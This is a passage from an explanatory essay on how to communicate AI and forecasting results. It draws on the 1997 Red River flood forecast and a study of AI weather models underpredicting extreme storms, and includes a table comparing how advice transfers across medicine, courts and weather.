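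People also learn little about rare events from feedback. In 1997 the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota. The city's defenses were a few feet higher, but the river reached 54 feet and flooded much of the city. The forecast did not include a range, which would have shown that the river might rise above the defenses. AI weather models may also underestimate extreme events. When Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all the strong hurricanes from a model's training data, the model forecast weaker storms in place of the strongest ones. A good record in ordinary weather would not have revealed this weakness.

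Hospitals can create some of the missing feedback by using the practice cases described earlier and by sending staff a monthly list of what happened to the people whose results they explained, including who received treatment. Hospitals still need someone to deliberately test the model for failures too rare to appear on that list.

### Sorting the advice

The table sorts the main advice by setting. The court column covers experts who testify to jurors unless it mentions judges.

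| Advice | AI in medicine | Courts | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what each number counts | Transfers directly | Transfers directly | Transfers directly |
| Give the share of flagged people who have the condition | Needs a local figure for the current version | Does not transfer to DNA testimony, but similar figures are possible for judges' risk scores | Transfers directly, because a calibrated forecast already gives the chance of the event |
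| Explain the cause of the result | Does not transfer if the model is opaque | Does not transfer if the software is opaque, so experts describe how others tested it | Needs adapting, by checking the output against physics and observations |
| Name the failure that applies to this case | Transfers directly | Transfers directly | Transfers directly |
| Ask listeners to repeat the result in their own words | Transfers directly | Does not transfer, though some judges let jurors submit questions | Transfers directly, preferably in drills before a storm |
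| Contact people when a result changes | Needs records of the version and who received which result | Needs adapting, because the prosecution, defense and court all have to know | Transfers directly, as an updated forecast |
| Leave the choice to the listener's own values | Transfers directly | Does not transfer | Needs adapting, because the costs fall on the public |

The last row changes most. Nondirectiveness protects people who will live with the consequences of their decisions. A juror decides about someone else and must apply the law, so an expert who avoids telling jurors what to conclude is respecting the court's division of labor rather than the jurors' values. An emergency manager also decides for others, but will often want a recommendation. A forecaster can reasonably say, "I'd open the shelters tonight," after giving the probability and explaining what could make the forecast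 wrong.
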